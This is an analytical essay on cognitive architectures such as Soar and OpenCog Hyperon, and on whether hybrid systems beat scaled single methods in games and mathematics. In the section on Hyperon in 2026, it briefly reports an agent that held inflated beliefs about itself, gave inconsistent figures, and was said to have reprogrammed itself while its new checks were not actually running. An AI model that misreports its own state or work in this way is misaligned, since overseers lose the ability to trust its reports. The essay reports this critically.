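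The book presents a theory rather than a working program. Anyone who wants to build such a mind has to decide which parts to include, what format they share, and which part acts next. A cognitive architecture fixes these choices in a single design of memories, learning mechanisms and control that is used for every task, so only the knowledge stored in it changes.

### One full cycle of Soar

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. The other, ACT-R, is mainly a tool for modelling human thought. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a working memory that holds the current situation and goals, and a long-term memory that holds if-then rules. Some rules propose actions, called operators, some compare the proposals, and some carry out the chosen one.

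Suppose a robot running Soar has to get from a hall to the kitchen. Its rules propose two operators, going into the dining room and going into the study, but no rule indicates which is better. This is an impasse, and Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate workspace for the subgoal of choosing between the two. There, the robot uses its knowledge of its own actions to simulate each move. The dining room has a door to the kitchen, while the study is a dead end, so the substate produces a preference for the dining room. This resolves the impasse. Soar deletes the substate, and the robot goes into the dining room.

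Soar then learns from the episode by a process called chunking. It traces the reasoning back to find which facts about the original situation the preference depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its result. Here the rule would be roughly "if a neighbouring room opens onto the room you want, go to that neighbouring room". The rule leaves out the colour of the walls because no step in the reasoning used it, just as colour dropped out of Michalski's checklist for cups. The next time the robot faces such a choice, the rule applies immediately and there is no impasse.

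Soar handles an impasse in the same way when no rule proposes an operator, or when the robot has chosen an operator but has no rule for carrying it out. A substate can reach its own impasse, which creates another substate. Within a substate, Soar can also plan, search the agent's memories or reason about what somebody else will do. It can therefore interleave methods without anyone specifying the sequence in advance.

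Chunking mostly makes an agent faster rather than better informed. A robot that learns a route by chunking, for example, could already work out that route. *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, a paper on teaching Soar agents, notes that chunking can also produce inductive learning if the reasoning in the substate includes an inductive step. The new rule is then only as reliable as that step. Soar doesn't chunk decisions based on numerical preferences, because those decisions could come out differently next time.

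### Soar's other ways of learning

Soar also uses reinforcement learning. Some rules give an operator a number for its expected reward, and Soar adjusts the number based on the reward that follows. These numbers affect a choice only when the other preferences don't settle it. A programmer can therefore give a robot a rule against collisions from the start and let it learn the rest by trial and error.

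Soar's episodic memory saves a snapshot of the situation after every decision, so the agent can later recall where it last saw an object. Its semantic memory holds general facts, but the agent has to store each one deliberately because Soar has no automatic way of learning them.

Some Soar agents combine these mechanisms. In one that Laird describes, the agent estimates the value of an action by reasoning about probabilities, chunking turns the estimate into a rule, and reinforcement learning then corrects the estimate from experience. Trial and error therefore starts from a better estimate than a random guess. Unlike a mixture of experts, this is an example of learning strategies that improve one another.

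### What Soar agents have done

The largest Soar systems date from the 1990s. TacAir-Soar, which has over 8,000 rules, and its helicopter counterpart acted as pilots in military training simulations. Together they flew every kind of US tactical air mission and communicated in standard military language. Researchers have also used Soar to control more than 20 real robots.

Rosie, a Soar agent begun in 2011, learns new tasks from instructions in restricted English. It has learned over 60 games and puzzles, including noughts and crosses, sudoku and river-crossing problems. For each, it learns the goal, the legal moves and any special terms, and it can generalise from a single teaching session. This is the best evidence of breadth in a single Soar agent, although Rosie starts with a lot of built-in knowledge about language and tasks.

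Other Soar projects aim to reproduce human behavior rather than to perform well. One model takes a word-association test, in which it must find a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "swiss", "cake" and "cottage". It accounts for 98% of the variation in how difficult people find the problems. That is a good result for psychology, but it doesn't show that Soar can solve harder problems than other programs.

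Laird, who has worked on Soar for 40 years, rates it against 15 capabilities that he considers important for human-like agents. He gives it eight "yes" ratings, five "partial" and two "no", the last two for a sense of self and a large body of common-sense knowledge. He concedes that a harsher judge would change many of the "yes" ratings to "partial", because he counted a capability as present once a few agents had shown it, which doesn't prove that it works across all tasks.

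Soar's leading developer most misses the ability to "bootstrap", which would let an agent start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and become competent at a wide range of tasks. Rosie needs close human guidance to get far, and it can't learn new abstract concepts on its own. The developer's role in Soar makes this criticism more convincing.

### OpenCog and Hyperon

Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has pursued the same goal through Webmind in the late 1990s, then Novamente, OpenCog and now Hyperon. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe Hyperon as an almost complete rewrite of OpenCog, designed to scale better and be easier to use.

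Each system has a shared knowledge store called the Atomspace. It is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of nodes. For example, a single link could join Ann, Bob and a book to record that Ann gave Bob the book. The nodes and links, called Atoms, can carry numbers such as probabilities. The Atomspace can also store programs, so the system can inspect and rewrite its own procedures. Hyperon has a programming language, MeTTa, designed for this.

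The main processes that work on the Atomspace are as follows.

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draw uncertain conclusions, such as that Bob is probably helpful because he is nice and most nice people are helpful.
- MOSES evolves programs. It starts each of several populations from a simple program and expands it step by step.
- ECAN allocates attention. It gives each Atom an importance score, which rises when a process finds the Atom useful and spreads to linked Atoms. The other processes concentrate on the Atoms with high scores, which narrows their search.
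- Pattern mining looks for structures that recur in the store, while clustering and concept blending create new concepts from existing ones.

Hyperon's neural components are newer. One library connects MeTTa programs to large language models. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes that Hyperon's core could be a form of predictive coding, in which a system learns by correcting its own predictions.

A shared store reduces the number of translators the system needs. If ten processes each used a private format, they would need 90 translators for every pair to communicate in both directions. With a common format, each process needs only one translator in and one out, for a total of 20. However, results that another process can read aren't necessarily useful to it.

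### When one process should help another

Goertzel combines these processes because of what he calls cognitive synergy. Each method of creating knowledge tends to run into more possibilities than it can search. He thinks general intelligence on realistic hardware requires methods that can help each other when this happens. Goertzel (2018) tries to make this idea precise in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*.

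He begins by defining what it means for a process to be stuck. Informally, it is stuck when it sees no step that is likely to bring the system much closer to its goals. The formal version considers every pattern *P* that the process might bring about in the system's memory and multiplies four numbers between 0 and 1:

confidence = the largest value, over all *P*, of *g* × *c*<sub>*g*</sub> × *e* × *c*<sub>*e*</sub>

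stuckness = 1 − confidence

Here *g* is how well the system's goals are met in likely futures that contain *P*, and *e* is the estimated probability that the process will produce *P* with the resources it has. The other two numbers measure how much evidence supports each estimate.

Suppose a useful conclusion has a *g* of 0.9 and a *c*<sub>*g*</sub> of 0.8. Logical inference has a 10% chance of reaching it, and the confidence in that figure is 0.5. If this conclusion is the best option logical inference has, the confidence of logical inference is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.04, and its stuckness is 1 − 0.04, or 0.96. Evolutionary search has a 70% chance, with a confidence of 0.9, so its stuckness is about 0.55. The system should therefore give the problem to evolutionary search.

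The formula doesn't quite match the informal definition, because *g* measures how well the goals are met, not how much the system improves at meeting them. If the system is already doing well, a process that can only keep things as they are would count as unstuck.

Goertzel defines two processes as having synergy if there are many situations in which exactly one of them is stuck. For example, out of 100 situations, only inference might be stuck in 25, only evolution in 20, both in 15 and neither in 40. If we treat being stuck as all or nothing, the synergy index is 0.45. Inference by itself could make progress in 60 of the situations and evolution in 65, but together they could make progress in 85.

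This index measures how well two processes complement each other, which they can do without helping each other. For example, two of SATzilla's solvers could score high even though they never exchange information.

Goertzel's cost inequality comes closer to the idea of help. Process A benefits from process B when:

cost of translating from A to B + cost of B's work + cost of translating back ≪ cost of A's work alone

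The symbol ≪ means "is much less than". In his example, the system has concluded that Bob is nice, and its goal is to infer that Bob is helpful. Suppose logical inference would need 100 units of computation to do this. If translating the problem into a form that evolution can use takes 5 units, the evolutionary search takes 20, and translating the answer back takes 5, the total is only 30. But if each translation takes 45, the total is 110, and the system should continue with inference alone.

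Goertzel conjectures that learning processes help each other most when they represent problems in similar, but not too similar, ways. Processes that represent problems in almost the same way tend to get stuck in the same places. If their representations have nothing in common, neither can use the other's partial results. When the representations are moderately similar, translating a problem from one to the other can keep its essential structure while losing some detail.

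This account of what interleaving requires is useful, but it doesn't show that any particular system has synergy. Its main claims are conjectures. Goertzel argues that PrimeAGI, the design then being built on OpenCog, has synergy, but he calls this argument "hand-wavy" and says that nobody had systematically tested the synergy between clustering and blending. The processes were also only partly inside the shared store, and some ran as separate software.

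### NARS and AERA

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is designed on the assumption that it will never have enough knowledge or time to be certain of anything. It gives each belief a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which in the simplest version is *n*/(*n* + 1) after *n* observations. After one observation of a white-gilled mushroom that was poisonous, the belief that such mushrooms are poisonous has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After ten mushrooms, nine of them poisonous, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is 0.91. NARS uses one logic for deduction, induction and abduction, so it is closer to merging the strategies than to coordinating separate ones. Hyperon includes a version of NARS.

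AERA, developed by Kristinn Thórisson, Eric Nivel and colleagues, starts with a small amount of knowledge and builds many small models of what causes what. It uses them to predict events and plan actions, and revises or discards those that predict badly. Its developers demonstrated a prototype that learned to take part in an interview by watching people conduct one. Learning this by observation is impressive, but the demonstration covered only one task.

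### The record across the field

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, give the broadest picture of what such systems have done. They estimate that about 300 cognitive architectures exist and examine 84, of which 49 were still active. They generally required an architecture to be implemented, have at least one practical application and appear in several peer-reviewed papers. They exclude the Society of Mind because it is a philosophical proposal, but include systems influenced by it. Most of the architectures that appeared after 2000 are hybrids. Only a few architectures, including Soar, ACT-R, NARS and OpenCog's design, explicitly aim for AGI.

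The survey collects more than 900 practical projects, or about eleven per architecture. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) mentions robotics, military simulation and intelligent tutoring among the applications of such architectures. This range of uses doesn't meet the definition of AGI, which requires breadth in a single agent. Researchers build separate agents on a shared architecture, and each agent usually has only some of the abilities that the architecture is supposed to support. For example, TacAir-Soar flies missions and Rosie plays games, but neither can do the other's task.

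It is often unclear how much of an agent's ability comes from its architecture. Rosie's perceptual system, for example, was an addition to Soar. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that publications often don't specify whether an ability comes from the architecture or from work done for one application, so they list every ability that anyone has demonstrated. Their totals probably overstate what a new agent could do without further programming.

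Comparing the architectures is also difficult, because their designers start from different assumptions and have different aims. Many tests don't measure task performance. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a review of systems that monitor their own reasoning, reports that the developers of the CLARION architecture focused on whether it makes the same mistakes as people, such as being overconfident in wrong answers. Other developers present case studies or describe what a new version can do that the old one couldn't.

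The 2016 survey contains no comparison with deep learning either. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left out DeepMind's and Facebook's systems because those systems solved particular problems and didn't form a unified model of intelligence. Laird describes a project that could provide a direct comparison. Its researchers want a single Soar agent to learn Atari video games, and they expect the agent to learn orders of magnitude faster than pure deep reinforcement learning. The project was just beginning in 2022, so he gives no scores.

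### Hyperon in 2026

Hyperon's most visible recent product is OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a large language model with long-term memory and symbolic reasoning. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from a partner organisation, the language model directs two logic engines, one based on PLN and one on the logic of NARS.

In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recounts a conversation with Max Botnick, the first such agent. Goertzel gave the agent a mathematical paper about honesty that he had written with the help of several language models. The agent objected that the paper assumed a system could detect its own dishonesty. It cited an earlier audit in which five of its seven beliefs about itself were found to be inflated, and only because a colleague had challenged it. Goertzel accepted the objection and added a theorem on compulsory checks between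 different parts of a system. The agent then matched the theorem's terms to components of its own software.

The exchange is interesting, but it is weak evidence for the architecture. A language model can produce a good objection to a paper without Hyperon, and Goertzel doesn't report what the same model would have done alone. The agent's figures are also hard to reconcile, since it later said the colleague had caught two inflated beliefs. According to the post's subtitle, the agent reprogrammed itself, but when Goertzel asked some days later, it replied that the new checks weren't yet running in its main loop.

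Goertzel doesn't claim that the agent is AGI, and he describes its Hyperon layer as thin. He gives no benchmark scores and no comparison with a mainstream agent. The design is close to one that Goertzel and colleagues dismissed in 2023, when they argued that neither current language models nor systems centred on them would reach human-level AGI. Goertzel responds that his team is gradually moving control from the language model to the Atomspace.

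### Why the results are limited

Critics of these programmes blame their shortcomings on parts that don't share representations, interfaces that people have to build by hand, and a lack of data. Much of the evidence for this explanation comes from the developers. Soar's rules can't work directly on images, so it has a separate system for visual and spatial reasoning. A programmed interface extracts symbols from that system, such as "this box is left of that one". Laird defends the separation because each part can use the format that suits it. But the rules can reason only about what the interface extracts, so a new kind of task may need new extraction methods.

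Lack of data is probably a more serious problem. Soar's agents have little common sense because nobody has supplied the knowledge and they can't acquire it on their own. Storage doesn't limit them, since Soar can hold tens of millions of facts, rules and episodes and still respond in real time. Language models learn a great deal from existing text, so some researchers now use them to supply part of the missing knowledge. *NL2GenSym* (2025), for instance, has language models write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language.

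Supporters reply that the approach hasn't had a fair test. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel recalls that the computing infrastructure of the 1990s was inadequate for Webmind, and jokes that Hyperon would be far better funded if he had invented Bitcoin. The infrastructure argument is reasonable, since neural networks also achieved much less before they had large datasets and fast chips. But that parallel shows only that early failure isn't conclusive. It gives no reason to expect the parts to work together at a larger scale, and Laird's complaint about bootstrapping isn't about computing power.

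Goertzel wrote *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* in August 2026, just after the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco. He still rejects the hope that one learning rule or one giant neural network will do everything. But he also warns against having AI agents turn dozens of research papers into code and combine it all at once, an approach he had heard about from many people at the conference. A component that works in a small test usually needs a lot of adjustment before it works at scale, and he thinks adjusting dozens of them together is intractable.

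He proposes adding one mechanism at a time, comparing the new system with the old one under the same conditions, and keeping the mechanism only if it helps. He also wants to test mechanisms separately and together, which would measure synergy directly. For example, if a system scores 50 on its own, 54 with a new reasoning method, 55 with a new memory, and 65 with both, the two separate gains would account for a score of 59, and the other 6 points would come from the combination.

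The project can't do this yet because the battery of tests doesn't exist. Goertzel acknowledges that the mechanisms might not produce synergy, that the tests might be too expensive or too easy to game, and that the system might still need a lot of human help.

He also suggests that performance might jump only when all of about 20 mechanisms are in place. This would make the theory very hard to test, because 20 mechanisms can be combined in more than a million ways and its defenders could always blame a disappointing result on a missing part. But he expects any worthwhile mechanism to improve at least some scores as soon as it is added, which is a prediction that tests could disprove. Researchers can already run a simple first test by comparing how OmegaClaw's language model performs on the same tasks with and without the Hyperon layer.

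## Do combined systems keep their advantage over a single scaled-up method?

The record of Soar and Hyperon contains no direct comparison with a single method given far more data and computing power. Work on games and mathematics offers better evidence, because researchers have built combined systems, removed parts, and measured the effect.

### What the bitter lesson claims

The best-known argument against elaborate designs is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He sees the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of the subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach that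 uses much more computation.

A researcher who compares two methods early can choose the one that later falls behind. Suppose a program full of expert knowledge scores 60 on a test and gains 1 point each time computing power doubles, while a general method scores 40 but gains 5 points per doubling. They draw level after five doublings, when computers are 32 times as powerful, and the general method leads from then on.

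Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, so his essay is not a case against all combination. Popular accounts tend to miss this point. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, for instance, presents the lesson as symbolic methods losing to data and computing power, even though Sutton's first example, Deep Blue, was a highly symbolic program. It won by massive search through legal moves and did hardly any learning. Sutton objects to building in what people know about a particular subject, and even there he allows exceptions, since modern vision networks still have some built-in structure.

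If the lesson applies to combined systems, the parts that hold human knowledge should disappear as computers improve, and the parts that turn computation into better performance should stay.

### How AlphaGo's parts share the work

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every sequence. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo uses neural networks to shrink the search. A policy network narrows it by picking out promising moves, and a value network makes it shallower by estimating who will win from a given position.

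DeepMind trained these networks with two learning strategies. The policy network first learned by imitation from 30 million positions in human experts' games, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. A copy then learned by trial and error, playing against earlier versions of itself, and came to win more than 80% of its games against the original. The value network learned to predict the winner of games this stronger copy played against itself.

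During a real game, AlphaGo runs thousands of simulated continuations. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *P* is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *T* is the total number of tries across all moves in that position. The constant *c* controls how much the program explores. In the following example, *c* is 1 and *T* is 100.

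| Move | *Q* | *P* | *N* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 70 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 29 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The search tries C next, although C looks worst, because one try is little evidence. If C's average stays at 0.20, its score falls to 0.53 and the search goes back to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

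AlphaGo evaluates each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, Silver and colleagues' term for playing the game out quickly to the end with a much cruder policy. If the value network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a win, which counts as 1, the position gets 0.7. The version that averaged the two won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one. The combination helps because the two evaluations make different mistakes.

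A component that is weaker on its own can work better in a combination. The policy network trained only to imitate people worked better inside the search than the copy that had beaten it, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015.

### What DeepMind took away

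AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how it started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind also dropped the rollouts and the hand-designed inputs, and merged the two networks into one. It kept the tree search and used it to train the network as well as to choose moves. Search finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network is trained to imitate the search, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

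AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master comes closest to isolating the effect of human knowledge. Master used the same algorithm and type of network as Zero, but also used human games and hand-designed features. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of their 100 games.

DeepMind also measured how much search helped. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. If the formula held over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. In a small case of useful transfer, merging the two networks added about 600 points, which Silver and colleagues attribute mainly to a shared representation that served both jobs.

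AlphaZero removed what was specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it with almost identical settings to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero lost none to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo. It needed to examine only 80,000 chess positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search much better. It still had the rules, a network shaped to the board, a few settings such as a maximum game length, and 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games.

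*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. But only the design was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one trained on chess couldn't play shogi.

MuZero then replaced the rules used in the search with three learned functions (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). One turns the observed board or screen into an internal state. Another takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and any immediate reward. The third estimates the best move and the likely outcome. The internal state needn't resemble the board, as long as it leads to good predictions. MuZero still gets the legal moves in the current position from the game.

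| Program | What DeepMind removed | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | – | Go | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, rollouts, hand-designed inputs | Go | Beat an earlier AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero | Features specific to Go | Go, chess, shogi | Lost none of 100 games to Stockfish |
| MuZero | Rules inside the search | The same three and 57 Atari games | Matched AlphaZero, and beat the previous best Atari method on 42 of 57 games |

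This history fits Sutton's prediction well. Each step removed something specific to a game or to how people play it, and the systems came to play a wider range of games at the same or greater strength. But every version still combined search and learning. Chess programs from the other tradition have moved towards the same combination. According to Scientific American, today's Stockfish pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of moves.

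The experiments on MuZero show how hard it can be to judge whether a part of a combined system is still needed. Longer searches kept improving its play in Go, but in Atari games the benefit stopped at about 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well with only one. Search had helped the Atari player mostly during training, so testing only the finished player could make search seem nearly useless. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version for Ms. Pac-Man without search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

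Games are also unusually well suited to learning without human examples. A program can use the rules to score every game automatically, and AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in its longer training run. A program learning to teach a class or run a mine can't practise that many times, so imitation may remain useful for those tasks for much longer.

### Hybrids for Olympiad geometry

In mathematics, the early successes came from hybrids with many hand-built parts. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, pairs a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine derives everything it can from the given figure. If it doesn't reach the conclusion, the language model adds a point or line, and the engine tries again. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. The engine can then show that the two halves of the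 triangle are identical.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solves 84% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the first version. Much of the gain seems to come from people extending the program's formal language, which raised the share of problems it can express from 66% to 88%. The first version solved 82% of the problems it could express (54/66). At that rate, the wider language alone would have raised the total to 72%. The other 12 points would come from improvements such as a better engine and better training data. This estimate assumes that the newly expressible problems were no harder than the rest.

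How much the neural network contributes is less clear. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) found that a program that added points at random solved 25 of a standard set of 30 Olympiad problems, about as many as the original AlphaGeometry. With rules of thumb for placing the points, it solved 28. The programs may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure the network's contribution exactly, but it suggests that a good engine and many attempts explain most of the success.

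Adding another method also helped. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) ran AlphaGeometry alongside a technique that converts geometry into algebra. Together they solved 27 of the 30 problems. As with SATzilla's collection of solvers, the gain came from combining methods that fail on different problems.

### From formal proofs to plain language

AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, covers more of mathematics. It searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and it learns much as AlphaZero does, with a completed proof in place of a won game. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some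 of them, whereas contestants get nine hours in total.

A year later, general reasoning models (language models like o3 that work in steps before they answer) did better with far fewer separate components. At the 2025 IMO, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits and without a geometry engine.

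This looks like the bitter lesson again, since the later models used neither the hand-made geometry language nor the human translators. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the two competitions had different problems and the later models benefited from another year's progress. It also doesn't show that one method was enough, because reasoning models learn first by predicting text and then by trial and error on problems with known answers. They also try and abandon approaches as they work, which resembles search, although no programmer has specified the search tree.

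In 2026, general models moved on to research problems. In March, Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had been sceptical of generative AI, as saying he would have to revise his opinions after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth called Claude a "hybrid reasoning model", but that is Anthropic's term for a model that can either answer immediately or reason at length, so it doesn't settle whether Claude combines different methods. Later in the year, general models proved a series of well-known conjectures, and formal checkers verified many of the proofs.

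### What a proof checker adds

A proof checker is entirely symbolic, so general models that use one are still combined systems in some sense. How much the combination matters depends on when the checker runs.

If a proof checker runs only after the model has finished, it helps people decide whether to trust the proof but doesn't help the model produce a correct one. If it runs while the model is still trying, it can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being correct. In 20 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. Without a way to tell which proofs are correct, choosing one at random is still right only 10% of the time. A perfect checker raises that to about 88% without making the model any better at mathematics.

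A checker can also supply the reward during training, as it did for AlphaProof and as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero.

All of this depends on having a reliable test of success that a computer can run with little computation. Mathematics, board games and much of programming have such a test, but legal strategies and lesson plans don't. Evidence from mathematics may therefore exaggerate how much the same combination would help across the full range of human tasks. Even in mathematics, a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement matches the original question.

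### Whether reasoning models are already hybrids

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he took DeepMind's two mathematics programs as a sign that AI was moving in this direction and predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out". The general models of the next two years proved that prediction wrong.

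Marcus has more recently argued that the general systems succeeded by becoming hybrids. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, a post from April 2026, he discusses the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He finds a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points at its centre, which he describes as classical symbolic AI. He also counts AlphaFold and any chatbot that runs code as neurosymbolic, because running code hands part of the job to a symbolic system.

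Marcus is right that products like Claude Code combine neural and symbolic parts. He also says that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. The leaked code can't establish that, because almost all software contains if-then rules. Researchers would need to run the same software with a weaker model, and the same model with simpler software, to find out how much each contributes, and Marcus reports no such test.

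There is better evidence that symbolic parts can save data and energy. Scientific American describes work by Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, on systems that answer questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. According to Mao, a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. A network that recognises the objects and passes them to a symbolic program needs a tenth of that, and with 7,000 examples it still reaches 92%. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, cites a hybrid that used nearly 100 times less energy than the neural system it was compared with. He concedes that its builders designed it for a particular purpose and that a general system would have to work out what each situation requires.

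Both hybrids benefit from symbols that a person chose to suit the task. Sutton expects this kind of help to be overtaken, and it is least available on the surprise tasks that test breadth. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements, shows how far the approach can go wrong. It now holds more than 25 million axioms, and the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

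The dispute narrows if we separate symbolic parts that hold knowledge of one subject from those that work on almost any subject. AlphaGeometry's formal language is useful only for geometry, and general models have done without it. A Python interpreter or a proof checker holds little knowledge of any particular problem and becomes more useful as computing power grows. Sutton's essay gives no reason to expect such tools to disappear, and Marcus can fairly call a model that uses them a hybrid.

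Researchers still disagree about whether people should design the combination or the model should learn it. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that scaling is not enough and consider designed hybrids the most promising path, especially where a system has to be trustworthy and explainable. Sutton says in Scientific American that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Mao hopes for a middle course, in which systems invent their own symbols and so become hybrids without hand-crafting. So far, the evidence from mathematics favours letting the model learn when and how to use general tools.

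### Bennett's fusion of tools and principles

Bennett argued in 2025 that AGI will need both a mixture of search and approximation and several guiding principles, which he calls meta-approaches. One is to maximise scale, by using more data, computation and parameters. Another is to maximise simplicity, as AIXI does. The third is to maximise "weakness", by preferring, among the hypotheses that fit the data, the one that restricts behaviour least.

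*Why Is Anything Conscious? (2024)* defines a rule as generalising if it fits a small task and also works on a larger task that contains it. For example, suppose a learner has seen that 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1. One rule allows only those two sums, while another allows all four correct sums of two binary digits. Both fit what the learner has seen, but the second is weaker because it allows more cases, and it also works on the larger task of adding any two binary digits. Weakness doesn't remove the need for an inductive bias, however. A rule that allowed four sums and got two of them wrong would be just as weak, so the result depends on which rules the learner's language can express.

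Bennett reports that, in experiments on binary arithmetic, maximising weakness improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% compared with maximising simplicity. But his original 2023 paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, gives the new rate as 1.1 to 5 times the old one, which would be an improvement of 10% to 400%. If maximising simplicity succeeded in 10% of trials, maximising weakness would succeed in at least 21% according to the first range, but at least 11% according to the paper's.

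On either reading, the experiment provides very little evidence about AGI. Binary arithmetic has exact rules, no noise and few possible cases, so success there may not carry over to photographs or conversations. More importantly, the experiment compared one principle with another. It didn't test scale or any combination of principles, so it doesn't directly support a fusion. A suitable test would try each principle alone and then together on the same tasks, much as Goertzel proposes for Hyperon's mechanisms.

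Bennett's general argument for a fusion is based instead on how much data and energy scaling consumes. He expects large models always to struggle with novelty, because new things by definition have few examples. He grants that scaling will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". The 2026 proofs count against the broad claim that large models always struggle with novelty, since nobody had written them before. They don't refute the narrower claim that these models need far more examples than people do to master an unfamiliar subject. Bennett could also count reasoning models as evidence for fusion, since he has already classed o3 as a hybrid.

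### What researchers expect

Sutton doubts that ever-larger language models lead to general intelligence, though people often quote him in support of them. In his essay, he wanted agents that "can discover like we can" rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered, and a model trained on human text contains many of those discoveries. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, when they should learn to predict what will happen in the world. He also said that they lack real goals and don't learn from experience while in use, and he expected systems that have such goals and learn this way to overtake them.

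AlphaGo Zero's victory over programs trained on human games supports this view. Training by trial and error answers part of the objection, since reasoning models now learn from the results of their own attempts as well as from text, but it doesn't let them keep learning from each new job.

In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scientific American reported that the vast majority also said neural networks alone wouldn't reach human-level intelligence, and that most wanted a large amount of symbolic AI included. The respondents answered before general models had won Olympiad gold or proved open conjectures. Their answers are also hard to apply to present systems, because a neural network that writes and runs its own programs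 is not clearly either a neural network alone or a combination with symbolic AI.

Leading figures were still divided at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Yann LeCun said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. Both had a commercial interest in their answers, since LeCun had just founded a company to build world models and Anthropic sells language models.

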